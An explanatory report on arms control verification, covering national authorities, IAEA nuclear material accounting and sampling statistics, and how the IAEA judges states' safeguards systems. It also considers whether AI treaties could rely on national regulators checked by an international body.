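# National authorities in arms control verification, and whether AI use rules could be overseen the same way

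## How treaties divide checking between states and an international body

A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) defined arms control verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party complies with its obligations. Some weapons are large enough to watch from outside the country, for example by photographing a missile silo from a satellite. Nuclear fuel, industrial chemicals and laboratory cultures are harder to follow because they sit in power stations, factories and universities, where nearly everything that happens is lawful. In those places, a national authority does most of the day-to-day checking. This is the government office that carries out a treaty's rules inside a state. An international body then checks the authority's work, but how much it can learn about the quality of that work varies a good deal between regimes.

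### Why a treaty needs a national authority

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Chemical manufacturers, university laboratories and freight companies must follow the law of the country where they operate, so each state has to turn its treaty obligations into domestic law and then find people to enforce it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons, has no international inspectorate, so it depends almost entirely on national enforcement. Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent anyone from making or keeping such weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. In CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, describes this as a positive duty to self-enforce a negative one, because a state that promises not to have these weapons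 must also stop others under its control from having them. He adds that the parties are states rather than governments, so the duty survives a change of government, as it did in Syria in 2024, and that it covers private activity as well as official programmes.

An international body cannot take over this job. It has no police or criminal courts, and its licences would not bind a customs officer unless domestic law gave them force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the best-known of these bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operates with the consent of states and cannot enforce anything unilaterally.

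The IAEA could not gather the raw information alone. Under its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the national authority keeps track of all nuclear material in the country or crossing its borders, sends the IAEA correct and complete information on time, and arranges inspectors' access to the places they need to see. Much of this work is coordination between ministries. For example, an education ministry may oversee university research on the nuclear fuel cycle while an energy ministry regulates uranium mines. The authority needs legally enforceable channels to both before it can write a full declaration, the formal statement in which a state tells an international body what material, facilities or activities it has.

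A weakness of this arrangement is that a government cannot declare what it has not found out, and an international body that relies on the declaration will not know about it either. According to CBW Events, past discoveries of illicit trading networks showed that a country can host companies that help weapons programmes abroad without its own officials knowing.

### The nuclear, chemical and 1540 regimes

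The nuclear regime controls uranium, plutonium and thorium in peaceful use. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody has diverted this material to weapons. Each state must also keep track of its material through a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), which consists of laws, records, measurements and national inspections. Plant operators report to the national authority, which checks their figures and reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors also take their own measurements.

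The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals that could be used to make them, which it sorts into schedules by risk. It requires every party to have an office called the National Authority. Companies that handle scheduled chemicals above set quantities report to this office, which submits the state's declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW routinely inspects declared industrial sites. The treaty also lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the inspected party cannot refuse.

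UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. It requires all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties, to have and enforce criminal laws, export controls, and border and customs controls that prevent the spread of such weapons. States report to the Security Council's 1540 Committee, which has no inspectors.

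In the nuclear and chemical regimes, national enforcement is meant to keep materials in peaceful use, such as plutonium in a power station or a chemical precursor in a paint factory. An inspector can check that the plutonium is still there. Under Resolution 1540, the enforcement is itself the obligation, and there is no stock of material that an inspector could check to confirm that a state has complied. In this respect, rules on how companies may use or sell AI would be more like Resolution 1540 than like safeguards.

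The regimes also differ in how closely they tie the international check to the national one. The model safeguards agreement, as reproduced in IAEA guidance, requires the agency to verify the findings of the state's system, make full use of that system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. One way to do this is to re-examine a random sample of national inspectors' findings. The IAEA must also take account of how effective the state's system is, but it must still make independent measurements.

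### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a factory declares forty drums of a controlled chemical. An inspector who counts forty drums and tests their contents has shown that the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true. She has not shown that it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, because there may be another drum in a shed across town. She can check correctness by working through the declaration, but she has no similar list of places to search for undeclared drums.

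For a long time the IAEA's routine work dealt mostly with what states had declared. In February 1992 its Board of Governors affirmed that the agreements cover all material a state ought to declare, and that the agency has the right and the duty to verify that declarations are complete. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that the basic agreement provides limited means of detecting undeclared activity. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors more information and broader access. Each state has to accept that protocol separately.

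The agency now has three objectives in every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect the diversion of declared material, the undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Diversion from a declared stock should show up as an error in the accounts. Undeclared processing at a declared site is harder to find, although inspectors know which sites to inspect. To find an undeclared site, they have to assess the country as a whole, considering its fuel cycle, its technical capabilities, and the ways it could obtain weapons material.

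A state's declaration can be incomplete because an operator hid something from the national authority, or because the authority knew about it and left it out. The authority is supposed to catch operators' omissions by checking that their reports are correct and complete before passing them on. How carefully it checks depends partly on whether international visitors might come. CBW Events reports that one argument for routine international visits under the Biological Weapons Convention is that a state expecting visitors has a reason to keep its data accurate and up to date. An international body in Vienna or The Hague, however, cannot tell from the declaration alone whether an operator or the government left something out.

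### States that cannot enforce and states that will not

The United Nations panel called for different responses to inadvertent and deliberate non-compliance. A state that misreads its obligations, or does not fully know them, needs advice, cooperation and help with building capacity. For a state that deliberately breaks the rules and threatens the security of others, the panel foresaw stronger measures, ranging from demands for clarification, through diplomacy, to Security Council action, which can include sanctions.

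Inability covers more than inadvertence, because a government may understand its obligations and still have nobody to send to the port. The panel found that Resolution 1540 had revealed states that were willing to carry out their obligations but lacked the capacity. Guthrie's account of the biological convention gives some ordinary reasons, such as parliament having no time for the bill, or the law passing without money to enforce it. By contrast, a state that is unwilling to enforce has the law and the officials but keeps them away from a particular firm, perhaps because the firm is profitable, has friends in the cabinet, or supplies the state's own weapons programme.

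Confusing a government that is hiding something with one that lacks inspectors does harm. A government that is hiding something may learn what inspectors look for if it is given training and equipment. Sanctions will not provide inspectors to a government that lacks them, and may lead it to stop reporting its shortcomings.

A government that cannot enforce the rules is hard to distinguish from one that will not, because either may file late reports, keep thin records and prosecute no one. An unwilling government also has reason to claim that it is unable. Offering help is a partial test. If the trained staff and new database arrive and the same firm still goes uninspected, lack of means becomes a poor explanation. Even then, both explanations may apply, since a minister may have told a conscientious regulator to look elsewhere, leaving it unable to enforce the rules. The panel added that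 consistent reactions to violations matter for deterrence and for broad support among states. Treating two countries with similar records differently will look arbitrary unless there is evidence about why each fell short.

### Four grades of evidence about enforcement

Restaurant hygiene is a simpler case with the same structure, and it shows what such evidence could look like. A tour operator that wants to know whether a foreign city's restaurants are safe for its customers cannot inspect every kitchen, so it would ask about the city's health department.

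The easiest thing for an international body to establish is that a state has a law banning the prohibited activity, with heavy penalties for breaking it. Without such a law, the state could not punish violators. But the law is weak evidence of enforcement, since a state can pass one quickly and never apply it.

An office's staff and powers are better evidence. The health department employs twelve inspectors, has a laboratory, and may enter a kitchen unannounced and close it on the spot. The powers matter as much as the headcount, because inspectors who need the owner's permission to enter will see mostly clean kitchens. For nuclear material, the IAEA guidance sets a requirement of this grade by calling for an independent authority with legal powers to do its work.

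There is also evidence that the office inspects and penalises. The department's records show the tour operator that inspectors made 900 visits last year and imposed forty fines and three closures. But the figures are hard to interpret. If the number of fines falls to four the following year, the kitchens may have become cleaner, the inspectors may have become lazier, or the owners may have started bribing them. The 900 visits may have gone to the same hundred well-run hotels. The department also compiled the records itself, knowing that outsiders would read them.

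The tour operator wants to know whether violations are rare, and no amount of the department's paperwork can show that. Someone outside the department has to check the kitchens, for instance by taking swabs in restaurants picked at random, or find evidence the department does not control, such as the number of food-poisoning cases at the city's hospitals. Completeness is a problem here too, because a random pick from the register of restaurants will never include an unlicensed basement kitchen, which may be the worst in the city.

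These grades do not always build on one another. Restaurants may be clean in a city with hardly any inspectors, because customers are fussy and cooks take pride in their work, and they may be dirty in a city that issues fines every day. But good results may not last without an inspection office, and a visitor would have trouble explaining them. The grades also help distinguish cities that cannot enforce their codes from those that will not. A city with no inspectors cannot enforce its code, but a city whose twelve inspectors make no visits has to give some reason other than a lack of staff.

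The comparison with restaurants has a serious limit, because a single nuclear violation can defeat the purpose of the whole system. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so a low average rate of violations is little reassurance. For restaurants, a low rate is good enough because a few dirty kitchens among thousands leave most diners unharmed.

### AI treaties with a compute layer and a use layer

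The international checks in proposed AI treaties mostly concern computing power, or compute. The verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) apply to the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time and deliberately exclude smaller activity. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires states to report training runs above a set size to a treaty body, but allows smaller runs without its oversight. These limits do not cover how people use a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes duties on inference, the running of a model after its training. A treaty could therefore have a compute layer, which an international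 body checks, and a use layer, in which national regulators enforce rules on what AI systems may do or how companies must offer them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes close to this design. In his scheme, domestic regulators could decide whether a risky model may go on the market, an international agency monitors the domestic regimes, and states without a certified regime may not import advanced chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, would also have an international organisation certify national regimes and reject states whose rules are lax or whose regulators do not enforce them. Under either proposal, somebody has to judge the regulators, because a certificate based only on the existence of a law would be weak evidence that the law is enforced.

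## How the IAEA tests a state's nuclear accounts

After the Second World War, countries that exported reactors and uranium asked customers to declare that they would use them only for peaceful purposes, and some exporters sent inspectors to check. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how these visits developed into a method that combined accounts of the material with inspectors' own measurements and with samples sent to a laboratory in the exporting country. The IAEA, founded in 1957, built on this practice and in 1959 adopted its first safeguards procedures, for a Japanese research reactor that used Canadian uranium. By 2024 it was applying safeguards for 190 states.

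### Who does what under the model agreement

The division of work comes from the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists usually call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires the IAEA to verify the SSAC's findings independently, and paragraph 31 requires it to rely on the SSAC where it can.

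These duties are in some tension, so in practice the IAEA treats the national accounts as a set of claims and re-measures enough of the material to make a large false claim risky. If it only read the accounts, it would end up endorsing whatever the state had written. Weighing every container again would amount to running a second national system, which the agency's members would have to pay for and plant managers would resent.

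Paragraph 28 sets the aim of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" in time and deterring states through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, for example 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors need a planning figure like this to decide how many containers to open or how accurate a scale has to be.

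The agreement also caps routine inspection. Each plant that handles plutonium adds 30 × √E inspector-days to the country's yearly maximum, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year would add about 2,700 inspector-days, and one that processes 2,000 kg would add about half as many. Each reactor adds 50. On routine visits, inspectors have access only to agreed points in a plant and to its records. They normally give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, but they may make some visits unannounced.

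How often inspectors come, within these limits, depends partly on how good the state's own system is, which the IAEA judges separately.

### From the plant's records to Vienna

For accounting, each nuclear plant consists of one or more material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material entering or leaving an area and take stock of what is inside. The IAEA sets the boundaries it will use based on design information that the state supplies before a new plant receives any nuclear material. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the design. A very large area would be convenient but would make the accounts less precise, so the size has to suit how accurate the measurements can be. A state can also ask for a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets, so that the IAEA can treat that step as a closed box with measured inputs and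 outputs.

The data start with the plant operator, who records the weight and composition of every batch and the readings behind those figures. Operators must also record how they calibrated their tanks and instruments, and how large they estimate their errors to be. National law requires companies to do this. In Britain, for example, 2019 regulations require every holder of civil nuclear material to run an accounting and control system, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Safeguards annual report 2024*. ONR is the national authority that enforces those regulations and deals with the IAEA.

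The authority turns the operators' records into three kinds of report. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) provides standard forms for them. An inventory change report covers what came in and went out, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month. Within 30 days of a stocktaking, the state must send a physical inventory listing, which lists every batch present, and a material balance report, which compares that stock with the books. The IAEA keeps its own running inventory from these reports and sends the state a statement of it twice a year, so either side can spot an entry the other has missed.

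The operator must keep the records behind these reports for at least five years, and inspectors can ask to see them. An inspector who doubts a monthly total can trace it to a batch and then to a reading on a particular scale.

### The material balance

From time to time the operator of a plant takes stock and closes the accounts for the period. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

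MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

According to the books, the amount of material present should equal the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The closing stock is the amount the operator found. Receipts here include plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include measured waste and material consumed in nuclear reactions.

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and finds 518 kg at stocktaking. By its books, it should have 520 kg, so the MUF is 2 kg. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for Congress, a gap like this could mean that someone has taken the material out of the plant. The material could also still be inside but unmeasured, perhaps as powder in a pipe. Or all of it may have been measured, with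 the gap coming entirely from the limited accuracy of the instruments. MUF can even be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained uranium.

A MUF figure therefore means little without an estimate of its error, and paragraph 30 of the model agreement requires the IAEA to state both. If the combined uncertainty of all the factory's measurements is 1.5 kg (one standard deviation), a gap of 2 kg is unremarkable. If the uncertainty is 0.4 kg, the same gap is five standard deviations and needs an explanation.

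Two kinds of error go into that estimate. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel. If a plant weighs 100 batches of 80 kg with an independent random error of 1% each, the error on the 8,000 kg total is only about 8 kg. Systematic errors repeat in every measurement, so they add up. If the scale reads 1% too high, the books will be off by 80 kg after the same 100 batches. Inspectors therefore take an interest in how the operator calibrates its instruments.

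When material moves between two areas, the sender and the receiver each measure it, so the IAEA can also compare their figures. The agency calls any gap a shipper-receiver difference. If the sender records 50.0 kg and the receiver 49.6 kg, the 400 g gap may just be due to a difference between their scales. But if the receiver's figure is lower in every shipment for a year, one scale is probably biased, or someone is removing a little material each time.

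Two independent records of the same event, such as these, are called mirror data. They are most useful when the people keeping them have no reason to collude. If one company owns both plants, a single manager may be able to make the figures agree. For international transfers above a small threshold (1 kg for plutonium), both the exporting and the importing state must notify the IAEA, so two governments would have to cooperate to falsify a figure.

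### Comparing the operator's figures with the inspectors'

A material balance is calculated from the operator's own numbers. An operator who wants to hide a theft can record a closing stock that makes the material unaccounted for (MUF) zero. An honest operator's accounts may then look worse than a dishonest one's because of ordinary measurement errors.

Inspectors first check that the state's reports agree with the plant's records, and look into possible causes of any material unaccounted for (MUF) or shipper-receiver differences. They then count the containers of nuclear material, compare the labels with the inventory list, and measure some of the contents. They may watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates for analysis, and check that the plant's instruments are working and calibrated. The agency can also bring its own equipment.

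In an invented example, a store has 200 containers, each recorded as holding 0.5 kg of plutonium, for a total of 100 kg. The operator removes 40 g from every container, or 8 kg in all, but leaves the records unchanged. All 200 containers are still on the shelves, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. The inspectors choose 27 containers at random, measure them accurately, and find an average of 0.46 kg. The shortfall of 40 g per container comes to 8 kg across the store.

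The IAEA calls this extrapolated gap between the operator's and the inspectors' figures the difference statistic. It complements MUF because an operator can falsify the accounts until they balance but cannot control the inspectors' readings, provided the inspectors choose the containers and protect their equipment. The comparison is also subject to error, because the inspectors' instruments can be biased and a small sample may not represent the store well.

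### How many containers to check

Inspectors can measure only part of most stores, so they have to decide how much to measure. If the operator of the same store used a cruder method and emptied 16 of the containers completely, again taking 8 kg, the inspectors would want a good chance of opening at least one of the empty ones.

Write N for the number of containers, n for the number the inspectors check, and d for the number that are empty. If they choose at random, any particular container has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all d empty ones escape is then roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure that the inspectors will tolerate, and solving for n gives

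n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 200, d = 16 and a tolerated risk of 10%, n is about 27. The formula slightly understates the chance of finding an empty container because it does not account for inspectors never picking the same container twice. The exact chance with 27 checks is about 91%.

So the inspectors can reach a 90% chance of detection by opening fewer than one in seven of the 200 containers. This small sample is enough because they are looking for the loss of a significant quantity, which would involve several containers. To have the same chance of noticing a single missing container, they would have to check 180.

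The number of checks also depends on how the operator spreads the theft. Taking half the contents from 32 containers would also yield 8 kg. By the formula, inspectors would then need only 14 checks, but they would also need an instrument that can distinguish a half-empty container from a full one. If the operator has taken 40 g from each of the 200 containers, checking any one of them could reveal the loss, but only with a fairly precise measurement. Inspectors can cover these possibilities by making quick checks on many containers and accurate measurements on a few.

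This arithmetic holds only under conditions that an operator may try to break. Inspectors must choose containers at random, and the operator must not learn which ones in time to refill them, perhaps with material borrowed from another building. The physical inventory listing must also be complete, because inspectors draw their sample from it.

### The limit of accounting at large plants

The IAEA can check accounts much more easily at a store full of containers than at a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, as liquids and powders. The hardest to check are reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract its plutonium.

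Suppose such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the overall uncertainty of its yearly balance is 1% of that amount, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator could remove enough plutonium for several bombs and leave a gap that ordinary measurement error could also produce. Even if the uncertainty were 0.1%, it would be 8 kg, and inspectors would need an uncertainty well below that to recognise a loss of 8 kg with confidence.

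The Office of Technology Assessment similarly found in 1995 that conventional accounting appeared unable to detect with high confidence the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that processed much more than about 100 tons of used fuel. A rough calculation shows why the difficulty might begin at around 100 tons. Used fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so 100 tons contain about 1,000 kg. An error of 1% would be 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

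One remedy is to close the accounts more often. If the plant in the example did so every month, each balance would cover about 670 kg, and at 1% its uncertainty would be just under 7 kg. A sudden removal of 8 kg would be somewhat easier to detect. A thief could still take 700 g a month, though, and the monthly errors would still accumulate over the year, especially any systematic ones. According to the congressional study, large plants would probably need "near-real-time accountancy", which closes the accounts frequently while the plant is running, but even this would probably not be accurate enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year. Instruments have improved in the three decades since that judgement, but the underlying difficulty remains, because an error that is a fixed percentage of throughput grows with the plant, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same.

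Slow removal is much more likely to escape detection in a bulk plant than in a store. If the operator of the 200-container store emptied four containers a year for four years, and inspectors drew a fresh sample of 27 each year, they would have a better than 99% chance of opening an empty one, because containers emptied in one year would still be empty at later inspections. In a bulk plant, plutonium removed in March appears only as a small discrepancy in that month's balance and leaves no empty container for inspectors to find later.

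### Seals and cameras

Measurements alone cannot establish whether material is missing from a large plant, so the IAEA also tries to make it hard to remove material unseen. Paragraph 29 of the model agreement calls this containment and surveillance and describes it as an important complement to accounting. Containment means physical barriers such as walls, tanks and containers, which inspectors can close with seals that show tampering. Surveillance includes cameras watching the doors and cranes that anyone removing material would have to use.

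Seals also save work, because once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can return a year later, examine the seal and rely on the old measurement. Specialists call this continuity of knowledge. It is lost if the seal is broken or the camera stops recording, and the inspectors then have to measure again, which is inconvenient but possible as long as the material is still accessible.

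The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan left nuclear material inside three damaged reactors, where nobody could count or weigh it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records that by the end of 2019 inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the material that was on the site at the time of the accident. For the damaged reactors, the agency relied on remote cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections, so that nobody could take material out without its knowledge.

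It is hard to say how much confidence seals and cameras add, because the chance that a determined government will get around them can't be calculated like the measurement uncertainty of a scale. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, since seals and cameras rule out some ways of diverting material and make others less likely, but it conceded that this contribution is very difficult to quantify. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the IAEA's assurance depends most on these hard-to-quantify measures at the largest plants, where accounting is weakest.

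### The problem areas of 2019

In its report for 2019, the IAEA said that operators who handled material in bulk generally met international standards for measurement and accounting. At 21 material balance areas, however, it found evidence of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting practice. The balances there had statistically significant values for MUF, the difference statistic and shipper-receiver differences, or a bias in the trends of these figures over time. The agency found no indication that anyone had diverted the material.

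Inspectors can find a statistically significant amount of material unaccounted for and still report no sign of diversion. Statistical significance means that random error is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be a badly calibrated tank, or material that builds up in the pipes and never enters the stocktaking. Such errors often leave a pattern, such as a gap that has the same sign in every period and grows with the amount processed. If an instrument is at fault, fixing it should make the gap disappear. The IAEA can also draw on seals, camera recordings and whatever else it knows about the plant and the country.

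A state planning to divert plutonium might prefer a plant known for poor measurement. A finding of "no indication" of diversion is weaker than a finding that all the material is present. But persistent gaps in a plant's accounts attract questions, so a competent diverter might prefer accounts that raise none. In either case, poor measurement makes a loss easier to miss.

The national authority should catch many of these faults before the figures leave the country, but in 20 states with nuclear facilities it had limited means of doing so. Outsiders also cannot follow the count of 21 areas from year to year, because it appears in a part of the annual report that the IAEA restricts to official use. The count became available through a copy on a law blog. The agency's board normally considers releasing only a general statement of conclusions and a background summary. Australia's mission to the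 United Nations in Vienna again asked the board to publish only those parts of the report covering 2025.

Some discrepancies are hard to explain innocently. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a research group in Washington, described two in Iran. The IAEA had found that nuclear material was unaccounted for at a research laboratory, and measurement error could not explain the gap. In August 2024 it also told Iran that, according to its final evaluation, more material was missing at a uranium conversion plant than it had previously reported. The institute connected the missing uranium with past experiments. The IAEA sought a technical meeting with Iran to discuss the findings. Such a discrepancy lets the agency ask a government about a specific quantity missing from a specific place, although the figure alone does not show where the uranium went.

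### A quantity that someone else can measure again

The IAEA (2014) told its members that nuclear material accounting, and checking it in the field, would remain at the core of safeguards, even as it planned inspections around each country as a whole. The method has lasted partly because uranium and plutonium do not vanish from a locked store. Nuclear reactions and radioactive decay change the amounts, but physicists can calculate those changes and enter them in the books. Any material that came in must therefore have left, turned into something else in a known way, or stayed where it was, whereas no physical law requires a factory's records of its safety meetings to balance.

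The material also remains available, so an inspector from another country can choose a container and measure it on a different instrument months after the national official has left. The plutonium weighs the same even if the official was lazy or took a bribe, so the IAEA can test the accounts without first deciding whether to trust the people who kept them. This works only for material in the accounts, and Iraq's secret programme before 1991 ran largely outside them.

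The IAEA can test a state's accounts only while its inspectors can reach the material. In 2019 it could not check the actual status of some material that Libya had declared earlier. It did not repeat its previous conclusion that all nuclear material in Libya was in peaceful use, and drew a conclusion only about the declared material. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the Security Council without proof of diversion if the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place.

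Iran has since become a much larger case. After attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and the IAEA (2026) passed this reply on to its board. In June 2026 the agency was still asking what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium and calling for inspections to resume fully, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA had earlier records of the stock, but without access its inspectors could not establish how much uranium remained or where it was.

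## How the IAEA judges the national nuclear authority

Most nuclear plants have no IAEA inspectors on site for most of the year, and during that time the national authority is the only outside check on operators' records. If it checks them well, inspectors find few errors when they arrive, but if it merely forwards the operators' figures, inspectors are the first outsiders to check them and have to resolve every error themselves, such as a mislabelled drum. The IAEA therefore judges the authority as well as the accounts. It learns about the authority mainly from its own inspections and correspondence, and occasionally from a review requested by the government.

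### What a state's system must contain

Paragraph 32 of the model safeguards agreement lists what an SSAC should cover. The state must arrange for someone to measure the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in each material balance area, and to estimate how accurate those measurements are. It needs procedures for taking inventory, for investigating differences between shippers' and receivers' figures, and for estimating material that nobody has measured, such as residue in pipes. It must also keep records, send reports to the IAEA, and make sure that people follow all these procedures correctly.

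The duty to check that people follow the procedures turns a bookkeeping system into a regulatory one, because someone other than the bookkeeper has to check the books. However, the paragraph does not mention staff numbers, budgets or penalties, so a country could have a written procedure for every item on the list and nobody to carry it out. In its guidelines for advisory missions, the IAEA (2021) makes the government solely responsible for setting up and maintaining the system.

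### How the authority's work affects the number of inspections

The model agreement's formulas only set a maximum number of inspector-days. Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how often and how closely to inspect within that limit, and part (b) covers the state's system of accounting and control (SSAC). The IAEA looks at whether plant operators are functionally independent of the SSAC, how far the state has implemented the paragraph 32 measures, and how promptly it reports. It also considers how well the reports agree with its own measurements, and how large and accurate the figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) are.

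Suppose two countries have identical fuel factories. In the first, government inspectors re-weigh a sample of containers every quarter, and the country's reports reach the IAEA on time and match what its inspectors find. In the second, the factory's accounting manager is also the government's safeguards officer, the reports arrive two months late, and one label in ten is wrong. Paragraph 81(b) gives the IAEA grounds to inspect the second factory more often. A government that wants fewer inspections interrupting its plants has a reason to pay for a good authority.

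A state would find it hard to fake agreement with the IAEA's own measurements. Filing on time is much easier, and a government that was hiding something would probably take care to do it. Paragraph 81(b) also covers the authority's independence from the operators but not from the government. Where the state owns the plants, the authority and the plant director may answer to the same minister, and the authority may be competent and punctual but unable to report what the minister wants to hide.

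The IAEA now considers the authority alongside other facts about the country. In 2014 the IAEA gave its members what it called an exhaustive list of six "state-specific factors" that it uses to plan inspections:

- the type of safeguards agreement the state has, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its SSAC, or of a regional system that does the same job
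- whether the IAEA can use certain safeguards measures in the country
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there

The agency described these factors as objective, technical and used consistently for all states, and promised to consult each state about them. They are meant to describe a country's circumstances, and the IAEA does not present them as scores. Counting a country's reactors, or the days its officials took to answer a question, is straightforward, but deciding whether a slow answer was due to obstruction or understaffing takes judgement. The agency tries to keep that judgement objective by having committees and senior managers review the work of the staff who evaluate each country.

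### Planning inspections around the routes to a weapon

For states with comprehensive agreements, the planning starts with acquisition path analysis. IAEA staff list the ways a country could obtain material for a nuclear weapon and plan their work to detect each one. They do this for every such country without judging whether its government intends to try. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the revised procedure that the agency finalised in 2024.

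A hypothetical country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant could remove used fuel from a storage pond and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. It could also mine uranium without declaring it and enrich it in secret. The staff assigned to the country, called its state evaluation group, estimate how long each path would take. To make the estimates comparable between countries, experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times.

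A path counts as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take between two and five years, and long term if it would take more than five. The group then sets a goal for how likely the IAEA should be to detect each path. The goal is higher for short paths and for those that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment.

The group also sets a target for detecting each step on the path. In a simplified example, suppose the goal for the used-fuel path is an 80% chance of detection, and inspectors at the pond have a 60% chance of noticing missing fuel. If the IAEA had an independent 50% chance of detecting the secret plant, the chance of missing both steps would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. That leaves an 80% chance of detecting at least one step, which just meets the goal. The 60% could come from the kind of sampling calculation inspectors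 use for a store of containers. The 50% would be much closer to a guess, because it depends on satellite images, trade records and visits to places the state has not declared as nuclear sites.

Finally, the group chooses the inspections and other measures that will meet the targets, and several levels of management review the plan. By mid-2025 the agency had used the revised method for 45 states. The expected number of yearly visits and other field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

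The IAEA bases the goals for each path on the country's technical capabilities in the nuclear fuel cycle, its type of agreement and the safeguards conclusion the agency has drawn. The quality of the national authority is not among these factors. A country with a large nuclear industry and an excellent authority will therefore face more inspection than one with a single research reactor and a poor authority. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) calls Japan a "model state" for safeguards, yet the IAEA jointly operates a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant to analyse samples on site.

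The authority's quality probably matters more when the group chooses how to meet the goals. If the authority promptly tells the IAEA when a plant changes its schedule, inspectors can time their visits well. If it lets the agency's instruments send data to Vienna, inspectors need fewer trips to collect it. With a poor authority, reaching the same level of confidence costs more, and the IAEA, the operators and the authority share the extra cost.

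### Weak authorities in 2019

The most detailed figures on national authorities come from the IAEA's restricted report for 2019, when the agency applied safeguards in 183 states. In roughly a quarter of them, or about 45, national laws and regulations did not sufficiently cover all safeguards matters. Ten of these states had at least one nuclear facility under safeguards, and an operator there might be able to refuse a request from the national authority without breaking any law. Most of the others had little for the law to regulate.

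Some countries had not set up an authority. In others, the authority lacked legal powers, money, technical skills or independence from the operators it was supposed to check. In 20 states with safeguarded facilities, the authority had limited ability to validate operators' reports. The safeguards arrangement relies on that check, and where it was weak, IAEA inspectors had to find mistakes that a capable authority would have corrected.

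The IAEA also had to make additional effort in 21 states to get the explanations or support it needed to settle its questions, including some about whether declarations were correct and complete. These may or may not be largely the same states as the 20 with limited ability to validate. The count does not separate states that could not answer from those that preferred not to.

States with an Additional Protocol must send the IAEA further declarations about their nuclear activities. In 2019, 23 of them sent none and another 18 sent theirs very late. Such problems had affected more than 30% of states with a protocol every year since 2013, and they kept recurring in more than half of those states.

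Other difficulties mainly concerned access. Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared nuclear facilities. Their national authorities had said those areas held no nuclear material, but the IAEA wanted to check, since undeclared material would not appear in the accounts. During the year it resolved one case and made significant progress on the other two, where it was still seeking access. About a fifth of states restricted or delayed their acceptance of particular inspectors, and about a tenth caused problems with visas.

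Despite all this, the IAEA found nothing in 2019 that it judged to be a proliferation concern. It could reach that conclusion without good national authorities because its inspectors take their own measurements. The finding is stronger evidence about declared material than about anything hidden. The agency had seen only modest improvement in the authorities over the preceding years. During 2019 it drew up a plan to help 19 states that had not yet sent a first inventory report or a first declaration under the protocol. By the time of the report, one had sent a declaration and another an inventory report.

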